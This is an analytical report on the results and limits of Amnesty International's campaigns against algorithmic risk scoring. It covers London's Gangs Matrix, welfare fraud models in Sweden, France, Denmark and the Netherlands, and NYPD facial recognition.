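# The impact, criticism and track record of Amnesty International's AI and technology advocacy

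## How Amnesty works on AI, and how London's Gangs Matrix came to close

Amnesty International is a human rights movement, founded in London in 1961, that investigates abuses, publishes its findings and organises its supporters to press for change. In its *2023 Impact and Progress Report* (2024), Amnesty says that more than 7 million people campaign with it and that its money comes mainly from members and the public.

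In 2023, Amnesty had 69 national entities, the larger of which it calls sections, and a central body, the International Secretariat. The Secretariat does most of the research and lobbies global and regional institutions, while the national entities mostly pressure their own governments. The national entities also raise nearly all of Amnesty's money (€355 million of €370 million in 2023), some of which goes to the Secretariat and to poorer entities.

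Amnesty Tech is the part of Amnesty International that works on technology and human rights. Its Algorithmic Accountability Lab investigates automated decisions by public bodies. An investigation usually starts with documents, data and interviews. Amnesty then invites the authority or company concerned to respond to its findings (the right of reply), publishes a report, and campaigns on it with supporters and allied groups. Sometimes a lawsuit follows, which Amnesty may bring, join or leave to others.

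In December 2025 Amnesty International published its own account of these methods, the Algorithmic Accountability toolkit. It draws on work in nine countries and territories to guide activists, journalists and affected people who want to investigate a public body's algorithm and then challenge it through publicity, lobbying or the courts. Amnesty writes in the toolkit that its investigation of Denmark's welfare system would have been impossible without affected communities, journalists and local organisations, which is a good reason not to credit any of these campaigns to Amnesty alone.

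### Judging what a campaign changed

Amnesty's impact reporting is of limited help in judging how much credit it deserves for a change. Amnesty counts "outcomes", meaning observable changes in the attitudes, behaviour or actions of those it tries to influence. It recorded 1,098 outcomes across all its work in 2023, up from 646 the year before. It classed 59% as concrete change and the rest as acknowledgements or commitments, so a minister's promise can count as well as a new law. The teams that did the work largely assessed their own results. Amnesty also concedes that part of the increase may come from fuller or finer reporting, and that change typically results from sustained efforts by many people and organisations. The total therefore counts changes Amnesty says it helped to bring about, rather than changes it caused alone.

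Accountable Now, whose member organisations submit to outside review, assessed Amnesty's accountability report for 2022 in its *Independent Review Panel Feedback* (2023). The reviewers agreed with Amnesty that the effect of advocacy on communities is very difficult to measure in the short term. They suggested returning to programmes later and giving the people concerned a chance to check the claimed results.

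A single campaign can largely be assessed by asking what Amnesty wanted, what the authority did, what reason it gave, who else was pressing for change, and what replaced the thing that stopped. Pressure from others limits the credit Amnesty can take, and a victory may achieve little if the replacement does the same job. More than eight years have passed since Amnesty's report on the London case, which is long enough to reassess it.

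### How the Matrix worked

The Gangs Matrix, in full the Gangs Violence Matrix, was a database in which the Metropolitan Police, London's main police force, scored people it linked to gang violence. The force launched it in 2012, after the riots that followed the police killing of Mark Duggan in summer 2011. It is an example of risk scoring, in which an agency rates how likely each person is to commit violence or fraud and uses the rating to choose whom to police or check. Welfare agencies pick claimants for fraud investigations in a similar way.

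Each local police command kept its own list, and the force combined them. The Metropolitan Police said that to be listed, a person had to be a gang member, corroborated by "reliable intelligence from more than one source". A gang, for this purpose, was a fairly durable, mostly street-based group of young people who saw themselves as a group and engaged in crime and violence. *Escaping the Matrix* (Ffrench and Whitfield, 2024) describes a looser practice, in which officers had no clear guidance on what counted as intelligence, and a friendship, or having been the victim of a crime that police thought gang-related, could be enough. Katrina Ffrench founded UNJUST UK, a company that campaigns against injustice in the criminal justice system, and Louise Whitfield heads legal casework at the civil liberties group Liberty. Both organisations fought the Matrix in court.

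Each person on the list received points for evidence of violent and weapons offences, and for intelligence suggesting that they had access to weapons, were involved in gang violence or were in danger from it. The total determined whether they were graded red, amber or green. The grade therefore combined the harm a person might do with the harm they might suffer. Police then shared the information with councils, housing providers, schools, benefit offices and the Home Office, among others.

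The Matrix is better understood as a simple kind of automated risk scoring than as AI, which most people now take to mean a model that learns patterns from data. The police described a points system and did not mention such a model. StopWatch, a group that monitors policing, described a set of algorithms that generated an automated violence ranking, while Ffrench and Whitfield call the Matrix "nothing more than a spreadsheet of names". The two descriptions are compatible, because a spreadsheet can add up points and turn them into a grade. The Matrix still matters to Amnesty's record on AI, since unreliable police data, hidden criteria and careless sharing would do much the same damage if a more sophisticated model produced the score.

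### What Amnesty published, and how the police answered

Amnesty investigated the database for about a year and published *Trapped in the Matrix* in May 2018. Its researchers spoke to more than 30 professionals who used the database, including police, and to community members and young people it had affected. *Gangs Matrix*, a statement from Amnesty International UK later that year, reports that the list held 3,806 people in October 2017, the youngest aged 12. Of those listed, 78% were Black, while by the police's own figures Black people made up 27% of those responsible for serious youth violence.

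Computer Weekly (2022) cites Amnesty's finding that 40% of the people on the Matrix had a harm score of zero, meaning that police had no record of their involvement in a violent offence. Amnesty also found that 64% had a green grade and fewer than 5% had a red one. Three quarters of those listed had themselves been victims of violence. The scores are probably the strongest part of Amnesty's evidence, because they can be compared directly with the Matrix's stated purpose of concentrating on violent gang members. The comparison of 78% with 27% is more open to dispute, since the people involved in gang violence need not resemble those involved in serious youth violence.

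Ffrench and Whitfield repeat two of the cases included in the report. In one, a young man lost a college place after the college learned that police had listed him as a gang member. In the other, a family received a letter threatening eviction unless their son stopped his involvement with gangs, when he had been dead for more than a year.

Tanya O'Carroll, then Amnesty's technology director, said the police should dismantle the Matrix if they could not bring it into line with international human rights standards. On 15 May 2018, days after Amnesty's report came out, Assistant Commissioner Helen Ball answered questions at the London Assembly, where the force defended the database (Shine, 2018, *Gang matrix review scheduled for end of year, assembly hears*).

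The Metropolitan Police later gave a fuller defence of the Matrix. It cited an analysis of 7,000 people who had been on the Matrix, by the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime, which oversees the force. Their convictions, cautions and warnings rose before police added them, fell sharply while they were on it, and fell more gradually after they came off. The force inferred that the Matrix reduced risk and saved lives.

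The Matrix may have reduced offending, but the pattern would look similar if it had little effect. Police tend to add people when their offending is at its height, so some decline is likely anyway. People also grow out of violence, and prison keeps them off the street. In early 2020, 1,063 of the 2,552 people on the list were in custody, according to the BBC's *Met Police remove 374 names from gangs matrix*. Awate Suleiman, a musician who later took the police to court, said that the Mayor's researchers claimed to have allowed for ageing and maturity but could not explain why being on the list should improve anyone's life.

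### From the regulator to the courtroom

The first official response began before Amnesty published its report. *Gangs Matrix* (Lander, 2018) recounts that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the United Kingdom, opened an inquiry in October 2017 after Amnesty raised concerns. The ICO confirmed the inquiry publicly on the day the report came out.

In November 2018 the ICO found serious breaches of data protection law. Police had not clearly separated victims from offenders and had shared the data more widely than necessary, and boroughs had applied the rules inconsistently. Local Government Lawyer's *ICO says Metropolitan Police have complied with gangs matrix enforcement notice* reports that some boroughs kept informal lists of people who had come off the Matrix. The ICO gave the force six months to fix the problems but did not tell it to close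 the database. The regulator's later summary, *Metropolitan Police gangs matrix*, still describes the purpose as valid and only the use as unlawful. The police accepted the enforcement notice and said they would go on using the Matrix.

A month later Mayor Sadiq Khan published his own review. *A Review of the MPS Gangs Violence Matrix*, from the Mayor's policing office (MOPAC), records that Khan had promised one in his 2016 manifesto, so Amnesty cannot take credit for it. The reviewers called a gangs matrix a necessary tool. According to OnLondon's *Metropolitan Police recommended to ‘comprehensively overhaul’ its Gangs Matrix database*, they also concluded that the share of young Black males on it was out of proportion to their likelihood of offending or becoming victims. This comparison is better than Amnesty's and supports the same conclusion.

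The number of people on the Matrix fell by 31% in the year after the review, to 2,676, according to the Mayor's figures, which the South East London Chamber of Commerce republished. By February 2020 police had removed another 374 people since the autumn and added 181, and the ICO said it was satisfied that the force had met the terms of its notice. The official remedies were then complete, but the Matrix remained in use under tidier rules.

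Suleiman reopened the matter when, after repeated arrests for offences he had not committed, he suspected that he was on the Matrix and asked the police. Liberty says in *Met to overhaul ‘racist’ Gangs Matrix after landmark legal challenge* (2022) that he tried for over 30 months to get an answer, and had to start legal proceedings before the police told him he was not on the list. With Liberty as their lawyers, he and UNJUST UK sought judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body has acted lawfully. They argued that the Matrix discriminated against Black people and breached their rights to privacy and data protection. Computer Weekly dates the claim to February 2022 and the police to early 2022, but Ffrench and Whitfield say January 2021, perhaps counting from an earlier stage of the dispute.

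On 31 October 2022, about two weeks before the hearing, the Mayor's office published new research showing that the racial disparity remained. Police removed more than 1,100 people from the Matrix, all in the green band, and promised a complete redesign. On 11 November, Liberty announced a settlement in which the force conceded that the Matrix had been incompatible with the right to respect for private and family life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The force conceded this on the grounds that it had lacked "clear, published, legally enforceable policies" for the Matrix until 31 October 2022 and could not show that the intrusion was proportionate. It did not admit racial discrimination, and because the parties settled, no judge ruled on that part of the claim.

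The settlement also ended the police's blanket refusal to confirm or deny whether someone was on the list. Police now had to answer requests unless a specific legal exemption applied, and to send the ICO their reasons whenever they refused. When they removed someone from the list, they had to notify the agencies that had received the data.

Amnesty's figure for the number of people left on the Matrix after the removals is hard to reconcile with the police's. Amnesty International UK's *Gangs Matrix review long overdue but must be 'dismantled in its entirety'* said that nearly 2,000 people remained. The Metropolitan Police's *Gangs Violence Matrix to be redesigned as focus on tackling violence continues* (2022) said that the 1,100 people removed were 65% of the list, which leaves about 600. Amnesty may have mistakenly used the total from before the removals.

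The redesign never produced a new Matrix, and the police stopped using the database on 13 February 2024, 15 months after the settlement. They planned to delete its contents within three months, which would have left people little time to find out whether they had been on it. UNJUST UK and Liberty objected, and the police agreed to keep the data until 13 February 2025, solely to answer requests from people asking whether they had been listed.

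### Who can claim the closure

On its page about the successor tool, the Metropolitan Police says that it worked with the Mayor's office to improve the Matrix, partly because of the ICO's notice. It says that the October 2022 research and the court claim showed this work had failed to remove the racial disparity, and that Londoners it then consulted worried more about violence in general than about gangs. The force and the claimants disagree about what caused the removals. Liberty attributes them to the lawsuit, whereas the police say that they acted on the Mayor's research and that this made a settlement possible. Both probably contributed, since the research and the court date were two weeks apart.

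Amnesty raised its concerns before the ICO began its inquiry, which led to the enforcement notice that the police name among their reasons for reform. Amnesty also published figures and cases that opponents of the Matrix used for years. Ffrench and Whitfield write that the claimants' case built on the 2018 report, and they also credit long-running campaigns and other legal challenges. StopWatch was publishing research on the Matrix at the same time as Amnesty, and The Justice Gap's *Met Police overhaul ‘discriminatory’ gang database* mentions that the law firm Bindmans had represented individuals on it.

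Suleiman, UNJUST UK and Liberty, rather than Amnesty, won the concession that the Matrix was unlawful under human rights law. When the ICO closed its file in 2020, Amnesty had won a partial reform. The police were still saying that the database saved lives, and they gave it up only after being sued. Amnesty's Oliver Feeley-Sprague said in 2022 that "we sounded the alarm", which is a reasonable description of what Amnesty did.

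### What replaced it

The Metropolitan Police now use the Violence Harm Assessment, an existing tool that they adapted. The force announced in *Met to use Violence Harm Assessment to identify most harmful individuals* that it would use the tool "instead of" the Matrix, but states on its questions-and-answers page that the tool is not a replacement for earlier ones that focused on gangs.

The Assessment differs from the Matrix in ways that answer several of the complaints in *Trapped in the Matrix*. It draws mainly on crime reports of knife and gun crime, aggravated burglary and homicide, and weights them using published measures of the harm each offence does. The score from a crime report falls by a third every 12 months. Police say they do not add people because of their friends or relatives, and they no longer share the list outside the force. However, police can still add intelligence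 to the score, and in most cases they will not tell people they are on the list.

The Metropolitan Police had 1,632 people on the new tool on 3 July 2026, according to its *Violence Harm Assessment figures* (2026). That is more than twice the number left on the Matrix after the 2022 removals, although the new tool covers all serious public violence and not only gangs. Of these people, 452 were under 18. Officers had recorded 61.8% as Black, while 44.9% described themselves that way and another 14.9% had not stated an ethnicity. About 80% of the people on the Matrix in its last years were Black, so the disparity seems to have narrowed, if the older figure also rested on officers' observations. Ffrench and Whitfield, who cited a figure of 67% for May 2024, call the new tool racially discriminatory and say that the police have been unable to explain that figure.

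In February 2025 Amnesty's British section widened its campaign from one database to predictive policing as a whole. According to Computer Weekly's *UK police forces ‘supercharging racism’ with predictive policing*, its report *Automated Racism* found at least 33 British police forces using software to predict crime, 32 of them for places and 11 for individuals, and called for a ban. The National Police Chiefs' Council replied that the public would expect forces to concentrate officers where people report the most crime, and that forces were working to improve their data.

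## Welfare fraud algorithms in Sweden, France, Denmark and the Netherlands

Amnesty has campaigned against risk scoring by welfare agencies in Sweden, France, Denmark and the Netherlands. It came closest to succeeding in Sweden, where the agency stopped using a model less than a year after Amnesty called for an end to its use.

### The Swedish model and what journalists found

Försäkringskassan, Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, had scored benefit applicants with a machine-learning model since at least 2013. According to Amnesty International's press release *Sweden* (2024), the agency automatically sent the people with the highest scores to a control department that deals with suspected crime. Its investigators could look through applicants' social media, obtain records from schools and banks, and interview their neighbours. In the agency's ordinary checks, by contrast, a caseworker allows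 for the possibility that the applicant made an honest mistake.

Lighthouse Reports (2024), an investigative newsroom that has examined welfare algorithms in more than eight countries, spent three years investigating the Swedish system with the daily newspaper Svenska Dagbladet. The agency refused nearly all their requests for information, including one for figures it had already published in its annual reports. The journalists eventually obtained data that the agency had given to the Inspectorate for Social Security, an official watchdog, for a 2018 report. The data covered more than 6,000 people whom the model had flagged in 2017. All had applied for temporary parental benefit, which compensates parents who miss work to look after a sick child.

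The journalists ran six standard fairness tests with advice from eight academics. One, demographic parity, checks whether a model selects people from different groups at the same rate. Another, predictive parity, checks whether the people it selects from each group turn out to be in the wrong equally often. A third compares false positive rates, the share of innocent people in each group whom the model selected. The journalists found that the model selected too many women, low earners, people without a university education, and people who were born abroad or whose parents were. Innocent people in these groups were also more likely to come under suspicion. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* adds that the model was poor at finding men and rich people who had cheated.

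The evidence is good but has limits. These two results do not settle whether the scores themselves were biased, because if one group makes more mistakes on its claims than another, even an accurate model will select more of its members, including more innocent ones. The data was also seven years old when the journalists published. The watchdog had concluded in 2018 that the algorithm did not treat applicants equally, but it used the same data, so the two analyses are not independent. The agency could have answered these doubts by releasing newer figures but chose not to.

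Anders Viseth, who oversaw the algorithm, denied wrongdoing. He argued that an investigation is not a disadvantage because a human investigator always makes the final decision. That is hard to accept, because Lighthouse Reports found that the agency delayed payments during investigations and that some parents could not cover basic expenses. The agency told Computer Weekly in November 2024 that the system complied fully with Swedish law and that people entitled to a benefit would get it whether or not the model had flagged them. It also said that publishing details would help people avoid detection, which is a fair reason to keep the exact workings of a model private but does not explain why the agency withheld statistics that were already public.

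Amnesty played a supporting part, reviewing the journalists' analysis and methods, making suggestions and discussing with them what the findings meant for human rights. On 27 November 2024, the day they published, it called on the agency to stop using the system immediately. David Nolan, a researcher at Amnesty Tech, compared the system to a witch hunt. He conceded that it was difficult to tell how the EU's 2024 AI Act would classify the system, partly because the agency had disclosed so little. Amnesty therefore based its demand on the right to equality.

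### Why the Swedish agency stopped

In June 2025 Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry into how the agency selected recipients of temporary parental benefit for checks, and whether this complied with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The agency replied on 5 September that it had used a machine-learning risk profile but had withdrawn it a little over a month earlier and had no current plans to bring it back. IMY's decision, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), closed the case on 18 November because the practice it had meant to examine had ended. IMY did not rule on whether the profile had been lawful.

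The agency gave Computer Weekly a different reason for stopping. It said it had withdrawn the profile to assess whether the profile complied with the AI Act, and did not plan to restore it because employers now sent the agency data on absences, which it expected to be fairly accurate. This may well be true, but the inquiry probably had at least some influence on the timing. The inquiry was about two months old by then, whereas the AI Act had been in force for a year, although its rules take effect in stages.

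It is less clear how much credit the press and Amnesty deserve for the inquiry. Computer Weekly writes that the journalists' investigation prompted it, which is plausible, since IMY looked at the same benefit seven months later. But IMY does not give this reason in its decision, and it names neither the journalists nor Amnesty. If the investigation did lead to the inquiry, most of the credit belongs to Lighthouse Reports and Svenska Dagbladet, which obtained and analysed the data.

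Withdrawing the system is also a smaller gain than a ruling that it was unlawful. A ruling would have clarified what other Swedish authorities may not do and helped people who wanted to challenge their own treatment. The agency can still say that it did nothing wrong, and it could build a similar model with no finding against the old one to overcome. In London, by contrast, the police at least conceded that the Gangs Matrix had breached the right to private life. The Swedish decision covers only one risk profile for one benefit, whereas Amnesty had asked the agency to stop using opaque AI systems in general.

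In Sweden, a government inquiry, SOU 2025:108, proposed that the agency should process more personal data, including sensitive data where necessary, to find errors and choose cases for checks. It also proposed keeping the methods, models and risk factors secret where disclosure might undermine the work. A separate rule that took effect in December 2025 already lets public authorities share more personal data with one another.

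Sweden's human rights institute (Institutet för mänskliga rättigheter) opposed a government inquiry's plans for data analysis and selection in its consultation response, *Remissvar över betänkandet Ett datalyft mot fel, fusk och frånvaro* (2026). The institute accepted that data and AI can help get benefits to the right people, and it welcomed better data management. But it objected that the inquiry had left the agencies to work out for themselves how to avoid discrimination, and had not analysed how the AI Act would apply. It found it remarkable that the inquiry had ignored earlier experience with AI in social insurance, and gave the withdrawn Swedish model and Amnesty's research on Denmark as examples. Amnesty's work had therefore at least entered the official debate about the new plans.

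### The French case

The French campaign is a lawsuit. The lead claimant is La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, and Amnesty's French section is one of many parties. The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), which runs France's family benefits, gives every household a score between 0 and 1 each month. La Quadrature du Net's *Application instituting proceedings*, the document that opened the case, puts the number of people affected at 32.3 million, including 13.5 million children.

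The score estimates the probability that CNAF has overpaid the household. CNAF builds the model from an annual survey in which its staff examine 10,500 randomly chosen files. For the version developed in 2018, it looked for overpayments of at least €600 that had built up over six months or more, tested 4,360 variables and kept 41. It then used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to give each variable a weight. The weight can be written as an odds ratio, and a ratio above 1 raises the score. A ratio of 2, for example, doubles the odds, so a household with a one-in-five chance of an overpayment (odds of 1 to 4) would move to one in three (odds of 1 to 2). Calling the model a fraud algorithm, as campaigners and officials both tend to, is slightly misleading because it predicts overpayments whether or not anyone intended to cheat.

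In July 2024 the claimants asked CNAF to abandon the scoring. CNAF did not answer, which French law treats as a refusal. On 15 October fifteen organisations challenged that refusal before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court (case no. 498440). They argue that the system uses far more personal data than its purpose justifies, that it discriminates, and that it breaches Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person.

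The dispute over Article 22 is about what counts as the decision. CNAF says that its staff decide whom to check and that 37% of households scoring 0.9 or more went unchecked over the following year. In La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en réplique*, a brief of December 2025, the claimants argue that calculating the score is itself the decision. They rely on a 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union on credit scoring, and point out that the chance of a check rose from 28% for scores between 0.6 and 0.7 to 63% for scores above 0.9. CNAF's own advisers saw a real risk that a court would call the process automated if it found that the score determined the outcome, according to the minutes of an ethics working group, *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025). The minutes also record that staff checked nearly all of the households in the top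 1%.

The claimants' best support on discrimination comes from France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseure des droits, who sent the court her opinion on 3 October 2025. La Quadrature du Net (2026) says she confirmed serious discrimination, but her conclusion is more cautious in the passages quoted in the claimants' brief. She considered their evidence enough to raise a presumption of indirect discrimination, meaning that an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, and considered that CNAF had not shown that there was none. She also rejected CNAF's argument that a check has no significant effect on the person checked, which is similar to the argument Viseth made in Sweden. Her opinion does not bind the court, and CNAF disputes that it should bear the burden of proof.

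In an internal study of October 2025, CNAF's statisticians compared the 5% of households with the highest scores against all households on benefits. According to the claimants, single parents, people on low incomes, the unemployed and couples with at least one foreign member were over-represented in the top group. CNAF told the court that its own study was not reliable or significant. The claimants reply that the study covered every household on benefits in 2024, so a bad sample cannot explain the result.

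Both sides can accept the figures for single parents in CNAF's minutes and still disagree about discrimination. Some 31% of single-parent files contained a long-running overpayment, compared with 18% of all files, so CNAF has a reason to check single parents more often. But single parents accounted for 27% of the large, long-running overpayments, while they made up 43% of the top 5% of scores under the 2018 model and 49% of the top 1%. A ranking can produce this gap even when every score is accurate, because checking only the top of the list concentrates checks on the groups with the highest average risk. The working group noted that checking more households would spread the burden more evenly, and that the only way to avoid variables that reflect a household's economic situation would be to choose files at random.

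The claimants would accept random checks, or criteria that staff design to catch serious fraud without discriminating. Citing the lawsuit, a group of deputies in the Assemblée nationale proposed an amendment that would have made checks random unless there was some sign of fraud. The question for the court is whether finding more overpayments per check justifies checking poorer families and single parents so much more often. CNAF acknowledged to the court that its targeting by its nature falls more on low-income households than on better-off ones, though less on households with no income at all.

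CNAF began using a new model in January 2026 and published its source code on 15 January, after refusing for years to release the code of the version then in use. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, filed two weeks later, examines the new variables. Average benefits above €1,400 a month have an odds ratio of 1.9 for the period before France began pre-filling income declarations and 2.9 for the period after. An income of twice the minimum wage has a ratio of 0.5 or 0.4, which lowers the score. The internal study also covered the new model, and the claimants say that the same groups were over-represented. CNAF has become more open during the lawsuit but has kept the kind of targeting that the lawsuit is meant to end.

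Ten more organisations have joined the case in support, bringing the total to 25. The claimants expected a hearing in spring 2026, but there appears to have been no ruling by early December. If they win, Amnesty will deserve a modest share of the credit. La Quadrature du Net had been asking for the source code since 2022, and the 30 exhibits listed in the January brief include an investigation by Lighthouse Reports but no Amnesty report.

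### Denmark and the limits of the evidence

Of the four countries, Amnesty did the most work of its own on Denmark. *Coded Injustice* (2024) examines Udbetaling Danmark (UDK), the authority that pays out most Danish benefits, and ATP, the pension company that administers those benefits for UDK. UDK combines government records on millions of residents, including their housing, income, family and citizenship, and uses models to select people for fraud investigations. It reportedly had about 60 such models in 2019.

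Amnesty's Algorithmic Accountability Lab describes its methods in *How We Did It*, an article for the Global Investigative Journalism Network. Between May 2022 and April 2024, its researchers studied laws and earlier reports, used documents that Lighthouse Reports had obtained, and carried out 34 interviews with officials, politicians, academics, journalists and people affected. They held two focus groups with a disability organisation and spoke to six women who had come to Denmark as refugees. They also filed many freedom of information requests.

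UDK gave Amnesty redacted documents about the design of some models. It refused a joint audit and full access to the code and data, saying the data was too sensitive and details of the models would help fraudsters. Amnesty then asked for demographic figures on the people the models had flagged and for the outcomes of their cases. UDK said it did not have the demographic data and continually overwrote its information on high-risk cases. Amnesty replied that statistics can be released without violating anyone's privacy, and that it is extremely difficult to test for bias without them. If UDK keeps no such records, it would struggle to test for bias itself.

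*Coded Injustice* shows a risk of discrimination but does not measure how much occurred. Amnesty knows what information some of the models use. One model, Really Single, tries to predict whether people who claim extra money for living alone have a partner, and it gives weight to "atypical" living arrangements. Amnesty argues that this could count against households with several generations living together, which are common among migrants. The concern is reasonable, but nobody can say how often this happens without the model's results. The evidence on Model Abroad is stronger because the model is designed to treat people differently, scoring them directly on their ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. However, residence affects entitlement to some Danish benefits, so UDK may have a legitimate reason to look at ties abroad, and a court would have to decide whether that reason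 justifies the method.

The Danish authorities disputed parts of the findings, and Amnesty included their responses in the report. Amnesty's article for GIJN records no resulting change to any model. The report had some influence in Sweden, where the Institutet för mänskliga rättigheter cited it as finding direct and indirect discrimination against several groups. That description goes further than the evidence allows, because Amnesty could obtain so little data.

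### The Dutch scandal and the four cases together

In the Netherlands, the tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers of childcare benefit fraud. Most were from low-income families, and people from ethnic minorities were disproportionately harmed. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, nine months before Amnesty published *Xenophobic Machines*, so the report cannot have caused the resignation. Amnesty says the report exposed how racial profiling was built into the algorithm that flagged claims as potentially fraudulent. This analysis helped to explain the scandal as a failure of design as well as of individual officials, and Amnesty could then cite it as a warning elsewhere, as Nolan did in Sweden.

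Amnesty wanted the Swedish and French agencies to stop scoring people, and it urged Denmark to find less intrusive ways of detecting fraud. Only the Swedish agency stopped, and only for one benefit. CNAF replaced its model with one that works in much the same way, and UDK would not agree to an audit. The agencies' stated reasons had little to do with Amnesty. The Swedish agency cited the AI Act, while CNAF and UDK defended their systems as ways to protect public money.

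Amnesty also had a lot of help from journalists, who supplied the decisive data in Sweden and many of the documents in Denmark, and from the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, which leads the case in France. Amnesty's record is weakest on what replaces the algorithms, since Sweden's agency has moved on to employers' data and may yet gain wider powers to analyse it. France is the only one of the four countries where a court could still rule on the model Amnesty is challenging. La Quadrature du Net wants the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretation of the GDPR would also bind courts in Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands.

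## Facial recognition in New York and the bans in EU law

Amnesty's demands on facial recognition go further than its demands on welfare scoring. Facial recognition is software that matches a face to stored images, live from a camera or afterwards from a recording. In *USA*, a 2022 press release from Amnesty International UK, Amnesty called on states and companies to stop using, developing, producing, selling and exporting it for mass surveillance. Amnesty also wants police and other government agencies to stop using it for identification, which would cover a detective searching for a single face. More accurate software would not meet these demands, because Amnesty objects to the technology for reducing privacy and discouraging protest, as well as for its errors and racial bias.

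Amnesty launched its Ban the Scan campaign on 26 January 2021, beginning with New York. San Francisco (May 2019), Boston (June 2020) and Portland, Oregon (September 2020) had already passed their bans, so the campaign cannot have caused them. Minneapolis passed its ban in February 2021, less than three weeks after the launch, so the campaign is unlikely to have made much difference there. The New York coalition cites all four cities as precedents on its Ban the Scan website, *Your face is not a serial number*.

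### The fight for New York's police records

On 15 September 2020, after a summer of Black Lives Matter protests, Amnesty's US section asked the New York City Police Department (NYPD) for records from the previous six months on facial recognition, drones and other surveillance technology. The NYPD refused the whole request in January 2021, partly on the grounds that disclosure would reveal investigative techniques. When Amnesty appealed, the NYPD dropped those reasons and said the request was too vague and would take extraordinary effort to answer. In July 2021 the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a New York privacy group, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel sued on Amnesty's behalf.

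The case went to the state's Supreme Court in New York County, a trial court despite its name. The court's first decision, *Amnesty Intl. USA v New York City Police Dept* (2022), recounts that the police waited until the day their response was due, almost eight months into the case, to release one contract amendment and some donation records. The police argued that this largely settled the matter, and said a search for the rest had returned more than 30 million emails. Lawyers for the two sides had meanwhile narrowed the request to about 2,700 documents. On 29 July 2022 Justice Laurence Love told Amnesty to request those documents again and the police to either release each one or say which legal exemption covered it.

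Amnesty announced that the court had ordered the police to share 2,700 documents. That overstates the order, since the judge had not seen a list of the documents and left the police free to claim exemptions. The police told him that the documents ran to over 50,000 pages and would take some 2,700 hours to sort and redact. In January 2023, he allowed them to argue that this was too much work (*Amnesty Intl. USA v New York City Police Dept*, Supreme Court, New York County, 2023).

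Amnesty and S.T.O.P. eventually got the records, and released more than 2,700 of them on 13 November 2025. Amnesty can claim more credit for this than for the closure of the Gangs Matrix or the withdrawal of the Swedish model, because it requested the records and was the claimant in the lawsuit. But the lawsuit only led to disclosure, and the NYPD still uses facial recognition.

### What the records show

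The most troubling case dates from New Year's Eve 2019 in Times Square. According to *USA*, the Amnesty International press release that accompanied the records, police ran a facial recognition search on two men after a report that they were not dancing, had no women with them and made people uneasy. One of them had been shouting into his phone "in a Middle Eastern language". In April 2020 police used the software to identify two singers because of the content of their music video. That June they used it on a Black Lives Matter protester who had written "cops should die" on social media. They also decided to keep monitoring a "controversial protestor on twitter" while acknowledging that there was no threat.

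Some of Amnesty's other examples are weaker. Police "seemingly" used facial recognition to find someone who had painted an anti-police slogan, but graffiti is an offence, so the search may have had an ordinary purpose. The records are enough to show that officers sometimes searched for people over their speech or apparent background, but not how often this happened. The coalition counts more than 22,000 NYPD facial recognition searches between 2016 and 2019, and the documents came from a negotiated search of police files, not a random sample.

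Amnesty also reports that the NYPD had spent more than $5 million on the technology by April 2020, and that it stopped tracking accuracy in 2015 after finding the error rate too high. The department points out in its general policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, routinely evaluates the software. These statements can both be true, because federal tests measure how well an algorithm does on a standard set of images. They cannot show how often the NYPD's own searches, many of them on poor stills from security cameras, lead to the wrong person.

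The policy is a general defence of the technology and does not address Amnesty's findings. The NYPD says it compares images only with arrest and parole photographs unless three senior officials approve a wider search, and does not use the software to monitor crowds or political rallies. It treats a match as a lead that officers must corroborate, and says it has never arrested anyone solely because of one. Requiring corroboration gives some protection, but a wrong match can still lead to a wrongful arrest if, for example, a witness then picks the same person from a set of photographs. The current rules require either a basis to believe that a suspect has committed or is about to commit a crime, or an imminent threat to public safety. The report on the two men in Times Square probably would not have met either test.

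### The camera study

Amnesty's other main piece of evidence on New York is a February 2022 study of the city's cameras. Volunteers marked more than 25,500 cameras in Google Street View images of road junctions. Amnesty and its partners then compared the density of cameras with census data on race and police figures on stop-and-frisk, the practice of stopping and searching people in the street. People in areas with more stop-and-frisk were more exposed to cameras. In the Bronx, Brooklyn and Queens, areas with a higher proportion of non-white residents had more cameras.

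Mahmoudi, Amnesty's researcher on AI and human rights, told ABC News that the analysis showed the NYPD's use of facial recognition helping to reinforce discriminatory policing (El-Bawab and Alfonseca, 2022, *More facial recognition technology reported in non-white areas of NYC*). The study does not show this, because it counted cameras whose images would be good enough for facial recognition without knowing which images police had searched. The NYPD says that none of its cameras can recognise faces live, but officers can search a still from a recording afterwards, so living near more cameras does make a person easier to find. Cameras may also cluster where streets are busier or crime is higher, and a simple correlation with race cannot separate these explanations. Records of where the searched images came from would be much better evidence.

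### New York's bills would mostly restrict businesses

The coalition supports two bills before New York's City Council in 2026. Int 0213-2026 would stop shops, arenas and other businesses open to the public from using facial recognition and other biometric scans to identify customers, and Int 0428-2026 would ban facial recognition in residential buildings. As Guerrero (2026) describes them in *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition*, neither bill would limit the police. The coalition's website says the council bills would also cover city government, but it lists only these two. The coalition also supports four bills in the state legislature, one of which would ban police use of facial recognition.

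The business bill has come furthest. *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'* (Lane, 2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration backed it in August and that 28 of the council's 51 members sponsored it. Under the bill, customers could sue for up to $5,000 for each intentional or reckless violation. Council Speaker Julie Menin had not endorsed the bill, and on 13 November S.T.O.P. was still urging the council to ban business use.

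Amnesty can claim some influence here. It sits on the coalition's steering committee, and the city's consumer commissioner, Samuel Levine, used its slogan in saying it was "time to ban the scan". But much of the momentum came from other concerns. Madison Square Garden had used facial recognition to turn away lawyers whose firms were suing it, hackers had exposed data on its visitors, and supporters feared that immigration officers would get such records. These arguments concern companies' use of the technology, and the mayor's support for the bill does not commit him to restricting the police.

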